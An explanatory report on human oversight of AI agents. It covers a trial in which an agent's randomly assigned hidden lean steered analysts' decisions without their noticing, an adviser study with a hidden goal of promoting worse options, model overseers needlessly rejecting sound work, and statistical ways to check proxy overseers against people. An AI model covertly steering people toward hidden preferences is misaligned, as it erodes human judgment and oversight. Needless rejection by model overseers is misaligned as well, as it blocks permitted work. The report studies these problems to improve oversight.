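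For the final recommendation, the coin also determined whether the agent leaned toward extending the service or ending it. The effect on analysts' recommendations was only 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The estimated effect on whether analysts recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110). These results are too imprecise to be reassuring, because each analyst makes only one recommendation and a simple comparison of 25 people with 25 others has a margin of error of about 28 points.

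The agent had probably influenced the recommendation before analysts came to make it. Once they had an estimate, the board's threshold largely determined what to recommend, and the agent had helped to choose everything that went into the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leans on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A prediction rule built on a few dozen recommendations can look more accurate than it would be on new ones, so this result needs replicating. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters for oversight because many organisations ask for human approval only at the end.

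### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the other, without access to their conversation with the agent. Of the 50, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that somebody had set the agent's views in advance, according to KIberblick.

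Forgetfulness doesn't explain this, because the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. Those who followed the agent on all four decisions were also about as confident as those who went against it at least once. Their average ratings were 71 and 73, respectively, on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it).

The analysts were asked why they had chosen an option, and someone who finds an argument convincing can honestly give it as their reason without naming whoever suggested it. So the 85% who did not mention the agent were not necessarily hiding its role or deceiving themselves about it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

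The 77% also needs a baseline, because some of the agent's arguments were presumably standard reasons for choosing a method, which an analyst might have given without help. Researchers could measure that baseline by having coders who don't know the assignments list the arguments in each answer. If 70% of analysts cite an argument after hearing it from the agent, and 40% cite it when they choose the same option without having heard it, the agent accounts for at most 30 percentage points. Wording nearly identical to the agent's is stronger evidence of influence, because analysts are less likely to produce it independently.

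The analysts' accounts can't be used to measure the agent's influence, whatever their reason for not mentioning it. If the hospital asked its pharmacists to note the reasons for each decision, a pharmacist whose choices followed a coin flip could write 40 sensible notes without mentioning the agent. Turner draws a similar conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI.

The Transmitter reports that the estate agents who denied being swayed by altered asking prices also offered sensible reasons for their valuations, such as the property's features and the neighbourhood.

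Ratings of the adviser are not much better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Each decision had one option designed to be best, so the researchers could tell when advice did harm. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 points on financial decisions. On those decisions, 79–87% of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A hospital that saw four in five pharmacists call its agent helpful would have little reason to suspect a problem.

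It is more useful to ask the pharmacists for the best argument for the option they rejected. Someone who can't think of one probably didn't consider that option. But this still doesn't measure deferral, because a person can know the arguments for both options and follow the agent anyway.

### When deferring is reasonable

Both options were defensible by design, so no analyst made a mistake by choosing the one the agent preferred. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and they had good reason to think a capable agent's preference was informative. In this trial it wasn't, because a coin flip determined it, but they couldn't have known that. A busy expert may sensibly accept a competent colleague's suggestion on a close call and save their attention for something else.

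The analyses done with AI also seem to have been better. 新智元 reports that a blind review found serious errors of method or coding in 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent, compared with 6 of 11 by other analysts who worked without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The difference in error rates is unlikely to be chance, but the 11 reportedly chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or in how seriously they took the task. Because there were so few of them, the true error rate without AI could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. If the benefit is real, banning the agent to protect the experts' independence would do more harm than good.

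People are not neutral without AI either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares human and AI analyses of a question about immigration. The human researchers' estimates shifted toward their own attitudes to immigration, while the estimates of agents instructed to hold an anti-immigration view barely moved. An analyst who follows an agent may be replacing one arbitrary influence, their own attitudes, with another.

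People's preferences vary, but thousands of users may share one agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues' agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs when it had no assigned lean, KIberblick reports. If analysts working alone split evenly and independently on each of the four analytical decisions, two of them would make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If they used agents with the same preferences and each followed their agent 86% of the time, they would make the same four choices about 33% of the time. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers worry about such false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

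The trial probably overstates how much people defer to an ordinary agent. Its agent was instructed to raise its view and argue for it. Without those instructions, it might mention both options or wait for a question. The agent does have consistent preferences, as the 91% shows, but the trial does not show how hard it would push them if uninstructed. The analysts also worked on a single fictional task with synthetic data and were not accountable to real farmers. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis.

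IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the effect. But the trial had only 50 people and could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts, so experience may still offer some protection.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This delay is very unlikely to explain a 72-point effect whose interval starts at 60. It matters more for borderline results, and the researchers could address it by reporting results for the later participants separately.

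### Testing the remedies

IT之家 and KIberblick report two proposals for how the agent could behave. It could ask for the expert's view before giving its own, or it could make the best case for each option. Both can be tested with the same coin flip, by measuring how much each one reduces the effect of the agent's lean.

To test whether it helps to record the expert's view first, researchers would randomly assign half the pharmacists to write down their choice and a one-sentence reason before the agent comments. In the 38 cases where analysts had already stated a preference, they still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, which suggests that recording a view first may help only somewhat. But those analysts weren't randomly assigned to state a view, and people may hold to a brief chat remark less firmly than to a written decision. The veterinary radiologists who had to record a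 diagnosis first did agree with their AI less often.

The agent's leaning must not depend on what the pharmacist writes. An ordinary agent that has read the pharmacist's answer might endorse it. The pharmacist would then defer to the agent less, but would also lose a second opinion.

Testing an agent that argues both sides is harder. The researchers should keep the agent's hidden lean and instruct it to present the best case for each option. Without the lean, the pharmacists would have nothing to follow, and the effect would be zero however they behaved. With it, the effect shows whether the agent's preference still influences them, perhaps through a longer argument or a warmer tone. The order of the arguments should be randomised separately, because people may favour whichever they read first. Recchia and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since people who read arguments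 for both answers moved less towards the model's answer.

Turner suggests a simpler remedy, a file of standing instructions that makes the agent state each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants an agent with this file. They should measure the effect of the lean and also check whether participants take a position or ask about alternatives more often than in the trial.

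Any of these tests should include planted errors as well as judgement calls. A remedy could reduce deferral by making pharmacists ignore everything the agent says, including its useful warnings. The hospital wants the lean to influence pharmacists less on the blood pressure tablets without making them reject more of the agent's sound dose changes.

The tests also need more people than the original trial. Judging from that trial's interval, two groups of 50 people, with each person making four decisions, would have an 80% chance of detecting a remedy only if it cut the effect by about 25 points, from 72 to 47. A remedy that cut the effect by 10 points could appear not to work.

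In data analysis, running every combination of choices can also make the agent's preference matter less, without changing anyone's mind. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, which an agent can run in minutes. If 15 of the 16 estimates exceed the cooperative's threshold, it hardly matters who chose the method. If only eight do, the board should know that its decision depends on judgement calls, and the analyst has to defend them. The pharmacist can't do this, because the patient either goes home with the tablets or doesn't. For choices like that, the hospital could have a second pharmacist decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's recommendation. If the second pharmacists often choose differently from the first, and the first nearly always side with the agent, the hospital has reason to suspect deferral and to run the randomised test on invented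 patients.

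## Why simulated overseers are a weak substitute

The full pharmacist study would need 250 pharmacists and could take years, while a language model could review the same prescriptions in an afternoon. Researchers therefore sometimes replace the human overseer with a proxy, either a language model or a set of rules. Lukassen and colleagues, for example, tested explanations on language models instead of people. Whether a proxy is good enough depends on what it is used for.

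### Three uses of a proxy

If a hospital uses a proxy to predict how its pharmacists would do with a new screen, the proxy has to make the mistakes that pharmacists make. Every mistake it avoids is an advantage if it does the checking instead of the pharmacists.

A model that catches more errors than people do may be a good replacement for them, but for the same reason it may predict their performance poorly. Using Anthropic's automated check to predict the performance of its human testers, for example, would have overestimated their catch rate by 75 percentage points. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) similarly describes models as consistent, rational and outcome-driven, but not as replicas of human decision-making.

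Researchers who study scalable oversight use proxies for another purpose, making a weaker model the judge of a stronger one's work. For example, stronger models argue for different answers to a question that the weak model can't reliably answer alone, and the researchers check whether the arguments help it choose correctly. The weak model's limitations have to resemble those of the people who will supervise, although it doesn't have to tire or hurry as they do.

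A small model supervising a large one may not resemble a human expert supervising an agent. A pharmacist may know less pharmacology than the agent but know something it doesn't, such as that the patient arrived dehydrated. A small model usually knows little that a large one doesn't, because both learned from much of the same text, so it may share the large model's errors and approve them. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found shared errors among sixteen language models that predicted survey results. Overlap was 0.80 overall, on a scale from 0, where two models' errors are unrelated, to 1, where the weaker model makes all of the stronger one's errors plus some of its own. Predicting surveys isn't oversight, but a judge with that much overlap would struggle to catch a stronger model's errors.

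People also have weaknesses that a small model may not share. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. A method that helps a weak model judge a strong one has passed a useful early test, but researchers still have to try it on people before anyone relies on them to use it.

### The argument against predicting people with models

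The argument runs as follows:

1. A study of oversight measures how people respond to a change, such as adding explanations. A proxy is informative only if it responds to the change as people do.
2. How people respond depends partly on tiredness, hurry, private knowledge and responsibility.
3. Language models lack these, or have other biases.
4. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's response predicts people's. They have to check.

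A proxy can satisfy the first premise without matching people's averages. Suppose explanations lower the pharmacists' catch rate from 52% to 44%, and the hospital has tried two proxies:

| | Errors caught, output only | Errors caught, with explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 52% | 44% | −8 points |
| Proxy A | 88% | 80% | −8 points |
| Proxy B | 50% | 56% | +6 points |

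Proxy A catches far more errors than the pharmacists do, but it would lead the hospital to the right decision. Proxy B is much closer to the pharmacists on average, but it would lead the hospital to install a harmful screen. A third proxy that caught 99% of errors on either screen would be useless, because it would have almost no room to improve.

Some evidence supports the second premise for tiredness and hurry. People checking an agent's code missed more defects when they spent less time on it, and Anthropic's testers blocked fewer commands late in a session, though neither result establishes that hurry or tiredness was the cause.

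As for the third premise, a model that receives each prescription in a fresh session never reviews forty cases in a row. It also has no queue waiting, no memory of the patient on the ward and no licence to lose. Researchers can describe these conditions in the prompt, but the model still doesn't spend time working through a queue or risk being dismissed.

A model's behavior also depends on how researchers ask. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment about giving money to charity. When researchers asked a language model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 in all 20 runs. When the model advised real people in conversation, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Researchers who had only asked the model to decide for itself would have badly mispredicted how it advises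 people, let alone how a person would behave.

Telling a model whom to imitate, for instance a tired pharmacist with 15 years' experience, may not make it a realistic substitute, because it might exaggerate the effects of tiredness. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested instructions of this general kind by giving four models the demographic details of real survey respondents. The models exaggerated how much those details matter. People's politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to about 67%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng didn't test richer descriptions or models trained on human answers, which may do better.

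The simulation can also lead to a different conclusion from the human experiment, as it did in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026). In that study, GPT-4o, now an old model, failed to reproduce people's biases and added its own.

### Five model overseers and their traces

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how models respond to explanations. It used five language models as overseers and varied how much an assistant wrote about its own checking.

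Each of the 19 tasks was a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as being cheap and having good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, some real customer reviews and the assistant's recommendation, and had to accept or reject it. Half of the recommendations broke exactly one criterion, and a review on the screen always revealed the fault. The recommendation came with one of four traces:

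- no trace
- a four-step summary
- a walk through every criterion, with statements that the assistant had checked it
- the same walk, plus a claim to have re-examined one particular criterion, which was false whenever the recommendation was faulty.

In half of the runs, each review was labeled with the restaurant's name, and in the other half the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Chen and colleagues ran every combination three times and collected 4,551 usable judgments.

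The traces didn't fool the models. Across all five, they rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the faulty recommendations at every level of trace, and 98% of those rejections named the right criterion. But some models also rejected more and more of the sound recommendations:

| Sound recommendations rejected | No labels, no trace | No labels, longest trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, longest trace |
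|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% | No clear trend | No clear trend |

The two Claude models, the only frontier models in the test, showed much smaller increases of 8 and 11 points. These could be due to chance, though a modest effect is also possible. Even without a trace, these two models rejected about a quarter of the sound work when the reviews had no labels.

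In signal detection terms, the models' sensitivity hardly changed, but their criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58 when the reviews had no labels, so they needed even less evidence of a fault before rejecting. People tend to err in the other direction. The physicians' answers in Sakamoto and colleagues' study correspond to a criterion of about +0.74, and people who checked web agents' work often accepted faulty results because the steps seemed sensible.

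These results aren't directly comparable, because the physicians saw no traces and the web agents' errors were often hidden on other pages, while the restaurant overseers had all the evidence in front of them. Chen and colleagues tested no people on the restaurant tasks and don't claim that people would have behaved differently. People with the same few reviews on one screen might also have caught nearly every fault.

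The study still shows how simulated overseers could mislead a hospital. When models act as overseers, long traces appear to cause needless rejections, and the remedy is to shorten the traces or tell the overseer to demand less proof. If pharmacists read a long trace as a sign that someone has already checked, telling them to demand less proof would make their oversight worse.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of trace. A researcher who used only Claude Opus 4.7 would have concluded that traces hardly matter, while one who used only Qwen would have concluded that they ruin oversight. The many judgments came from only five overseers and 19 tasks, and running these again adds little information about other overseers or tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore treated the task, rather than the individual judgment, as the unit of analysis.

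When the reviews had no labels, the stated reason for about 60% of needless rejections was that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. That is a sensible complaint, which a careful person might also make, and it disappeared once the reviews were labelled. It is stranger that the three susceptible models still rejected more sound work as the trace grew, even with labels. In about half of those cases, the stated reason was that no review positively confirmed a criterion.

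Qwen's stated confidence did little to indicate when it had wrongly rejected sound work. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 in those cases, compared with 94.9 when Qwen rightly accepted the work. Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower when it made the same error.

A hospital that wants to replace its checkers mainly needs to know how much harm needless rejections would do. Without labels, adding the detailed trace cut missed faults from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are faulty and missing a fault is 20 times as harmful as a needless rejection. The total harm, measured in needless rejections, then rises from 368 to 480. If half of the changes were faulty, it would fall from 335 to 300. Adding the same trace could therefore improve the model's results in a test with many planted errors and worsen them on a ward with fewer.

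### Trust ratings that match people and choices that don't

A simulated overseer may answer a questionnaire much as people do and still make different choices from them. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) repeated two well-known human experiments on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it does better than a person.

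In mid-2024, researchers asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All eight rated the human experts higher on average. The human participants in the original study had also trusted experts more on 77% of the tasks, and the models' ratings favoured experts on mostly the same ones. From these ratings alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that the models were good stand-ins for people.

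The second experiment showed each model ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always chose the better predictor would have bet on the algorithm half the time. The models bet on it in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance, and some still bet on it when it was clearly worse. In the human experiment, people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

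When Bo and colleagues reran both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, the average gap in trust ratings almost vanished. The newer models also rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse, and they bet on the better predictor much more reliably. Bo and colleagues warn that these improvements in decision-making may make the models less suitable for simulating people, who do have biases about algorithms.

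The hospital would therefore have to recheck its proxy whenever the model behind it changes. The six "newer" models are no longer new, and a check from 2024 would have been out of date less than two years later.

The betting experiment is also relevant to research that uses weak models as judges. As a group, the smaller models were worse than the larger ones at finding the better predictor, and more likely to bet on the algorithm when the expert was clearly better. A small judge may therefore have a bias towards algorithms as well as less knowledge, and that bias would make it a poor stand-in for a sceptical human overseer.

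### Predicting experts

The average person may be easier to predict than an expert with unusual knowledge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Ten researchers scored research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other.

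Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models' agreement rates were indistinguishable from chance (50%).

The failures have some familiar causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Only Fable 5 consistently did better with more reasoning, rising from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. Limiting how much a model reasons is the obvious way to simulate a hurried expert, but this result suggests it would make little difference for many models.

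The human benchmark is also uncertain. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confident answers, so the 77% describes pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for agreement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that both the researchers and the models needed more time and resources. But a pharmacist often has less than ten minutes, so a proxy for that pharmacist has to predict a quick judgment.

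A model that predicts experts poorly may still be good at the work itself. In Sherburn's (2026) *TasteVal*, models designed AI experiments and drew conclusions from them while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power to match the best human attempts. The two benchmarks tested different models on different parts of research, so they can't show that any one model is both good at research and bad at predicting experts. Still, a hospital shouldn't take a model's high score on a pharmacy exam as evidence that it can predict what pharmacists will do.

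### What simulated survey answers add

Survey research has the best measurements of how well simulated people can stand in for real ones. Bang and colleagues count a simulator as worth *r* respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a survey of *r* random people. Their sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each on 961 questions from older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training.

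Those are useful numbers for a small survey, but they are averages. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Averages are also a poor guide to individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, none of the four models predicted individual answers better than the best simple statistical method based on demographics. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

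Bang and colleagues found that larger models predicted overall results better, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that larger models did not fix poor individual predictions or exaggerated differences between groups. These findings can both be true because errors about individuals partly cancel in an average. Averaging does not correct the differences between groups, which the models made two to four times too large. A study of oversight usually compares groups, such as pharmacists with and without explanations, or novices and experts.

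Most of the models in Bang and colleagues' study estimated what percentage of people would choose each answer, rather than playing a respondent. The hospital could likewise ask a model how many pharmacists in 100 would miss the outdated kidney test. A model that spots the error at once might still predict that people often miss it, so its forecast could be much closer to the pharmacists' actual miss rate than its own performance would be. In the surveys, simulating a panel of sixteen people didn't consistently improve on a direct estimate.

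But survey answers are static. *SimBench* (2025), a large benchmark of how well models simulate groups of people, acknowledges that distributions of answers don't fully capture interactive behaviour. A pharmacist supervising a live agent changes what the agent does next, which changes what the pharmacist sees.

### What proxies are good for

Simulated overseers are cheap and fast, and researchers can repeat the same test exactly. In the restaurant study, each model judged the same task under eight combinations of trace and label, three times each. A person would have recognised the restaurants by the second round. Using the same model on every version of a screen also removes the differences between participants, which are why human studies need so many people. However, models can change their decisions between identical runs. MiniMax did so in about 17% of cases, compared with 1% for the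 Claude models.

Simulated overseers are well suited to pilots, because they don't need to err like people to expose flaws in a study's design. Before recruiting pharmacists, the hospital could have several models review the 40 cases. If none of them can find a particular error even with unlimited time, the record may not contain enough evidence to detect it. If a model can pick out the faulty changes from the placebo text alone, that text contains unintended clues. Models can also find ambiguous instructions and broken buttons, and a model that is better than people will find some problems sooner.

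A rule can also do part of the scoring. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask unnecessary questions, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when only one draft fits the request. They needed thousands of labelled interventions, so they wrote a rule that used information about which request was ambiguous to intervene whenever the agent asked an unnecessary question.

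Zavattari and colleagues checked the rule against two people who judged 60 episodes without seeing its verdicts. Agreement was κ = 0.90 with the independent annotator and 0.93 with the first author. The independent annotator had pressed the wrong key three times, and κ was 0.79 before the researchers corrected this. In a separate comparison of episodes before and after a fix to the agent, the need for interventions fell by 81% by the annotator's judgments and 87% by the rule.

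That is good evidence that the rule identifies the interventions an attentive person would make, but it doesn't show how many of them a busy supervisor would make. Zavattari and colleagues also simulated an overseer with limited attention, who watched only some episodes and paid closer attention when trust was low. They state that they didn't validate this part against people, and its results were unstable in small samples. The task also had three items on the screen and a correct answer written into the rule. A rule for discharge prescriptions would first need the expert panel's verdicts on every case.

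### Checking a proxy against people

If the hospital wants to use a proxy for prediction, it should have pharmacists and the proxy review some of the same cases. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) uses this approach to study reliance, repeating an earlier human study with simulated users.

The shared cases should be a random sample, with some of every kind of error, and both the pharmacists and the proxy should see them on every screen that the hospital wants to compare. The hospital can then compare four things:

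- the share of faulty changes that each catches
- the share of sound changes that each rejects
- which errors each finds hard
- how much each of these changes when explanations appear.

The last comparison is the most important and the most expensive. With 100 pharmacist decisions per screen, each by a different person, the margin of error for the effect on catch rates is about 14 points, which is too wide for the hospital to tell Proxy A from Proxy B. Checking that a proxy responds as people do takes about as many people as measuring people's response directly, so the proxy saves money only if the hospital then uses it for several similar screens.

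Agreement between proxies can't replace this check. When Bang and colleagues' best simulator missed a survey result by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. All sixteen models together gave as much information as 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone.

Real answers helped far more. When Bang and colleagues gave the best model the true results of three other questions from the same poll, its worth rose from 31 respondents to 38.5. When they gave it the results for half of the poll's questions, its worth rose to 50.5. The hospital could likewise give a model the pharmacists' actual catch rates for some errors and ask it to forecast the rates for the rest.

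Another option is to measure the pharmacists' catch rate on the old screen and use the proxy only for the change:

Estimate for the new screen = people's result on the old screen + (proxy's result on the new screen − proxy's result on the old screen)

Subtraction cancels any error that the proxy makes equally on both screens. Whether this correction beats using the proxy's result directly depends on the correlation ρ between its errors on the two screens. If the errors are the same size, the correction multiplies the expected squared error by 2(1 − ρ), so the squared error falls to 40% of its original value when ρ is 0.8 but grows when ρ is below 0.5. In the surveys, the correlation between errors for a subgroup and for the whole population was between 0.68 and 0.89, and the correction raised the number of subgroup members the best model was worth from 27 to 116. The hospital would have to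 find out whether the proxy's errors on the two screens are as closely correlated.

### Correcting the proxy's estimate

Suppose a proxy catches 90% of 1,000 faulty changes. The hospital draws another 100 faulty changes from the same pool and gives each to the proxy and to a different pharmacist. The proxy catches 88 of them and the pharmacists 52, so the proxy's rate is 36 points too high:

Corrected estimate = 90 − (88 − 52) = 90 − 36 = 54%

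The estimate is slightly higher than the pharmacists' own 52% because the 100 shared cases were a little harder for the proxy than the other 1,000. The correction assumes that these cases were harder for people too. This method is a form of prediction-powered inference, which gives valid results even if the proxy is poor, provided the shared cases are a random sample.

A valid result isn't necessarily a more precise one. That depends on whether the proxy and the pharmacists catch the same errors. Suppose the 100 shared cases turned out like this:

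| | Pharmacist caught it | Pharmacist missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy caught it | 50 | 38 | 88 |
| Proxy missed it | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The corrected estimate of 54% has a margin of error of about 10.4 points, compared with 9.8 for the pharmacists' own result of 52%. The 1,000 extra cases made the estimate slightly less precise because the proxy and the pharmacists disagree on 40 of the 100 shared cases, which adds noise to the correction. Running the proxy on a million cases would only reduce the margin to 10.2 points.

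Giving the proxy less weight avoids the loss. The best weight is about 0.37, which gives an estimate of 52 + 0.37 × (90 − 88) ≈ 52.7%, with a margin of 9.5 points. That is as precise as using about 107 pharmacist decisions, so the proxy replaces about seven decisions. Without correction, the proxy's 90% would be about as accurate as asking two pharmacists.

A closer match would help much more. If the proxy caught 53 of the shared errors and disagreed with the pharmacists on only 5 of the 100, the margin would fall to about 5.4 points, which would otherwise take more than 300 pharmacist decisions. But two pharmacists often disagree about the same case, so no proxy can be expected to match each of them that closely.

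The correction also has to come from the screen in question. If the hospital subtracts 36 points from the proxy's result on a new screen with explanations, it assumes that explanations affect the proxy and the pharmacists equally, which is what it set out to discover. It needs shared cases on both screens:

Corrected effect = proxy's effect on all cases + (people's effect on shared cases − proxy's effect on shared cases)

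Bang and colleagues' results suggest spreading human effort across all the questions. With an average of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and adding the best simulator was equivalent to having 81 respondents, while asking 100 people half of the questions and simulating the rest was equivalent to having 72. For the hospital, this favours having pharmacists review a few errors of every kind over leaving one kind entirely to the proxy.

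No correction can recover what is missing from the shared sample. Suppose the pharmacists reviewed their 100 cases in the first hour of a shift, but would catch only 34% late in the shift. If half of the hospital's prescriptions come late, the true rate is about 44%, but the corrected estimate stays at 54%, and more runs of the proxy would only make the hospital more confident in it. The same problem arises if the pharmacists in the study knew that nobody would take the tablets, had never met the patients, or saw far more errors than they would on the ward. The hospital has to draw its shared cases from the whole shift, at the normal pace of work, and record the time of each decision if the estimate is to include fatigue.
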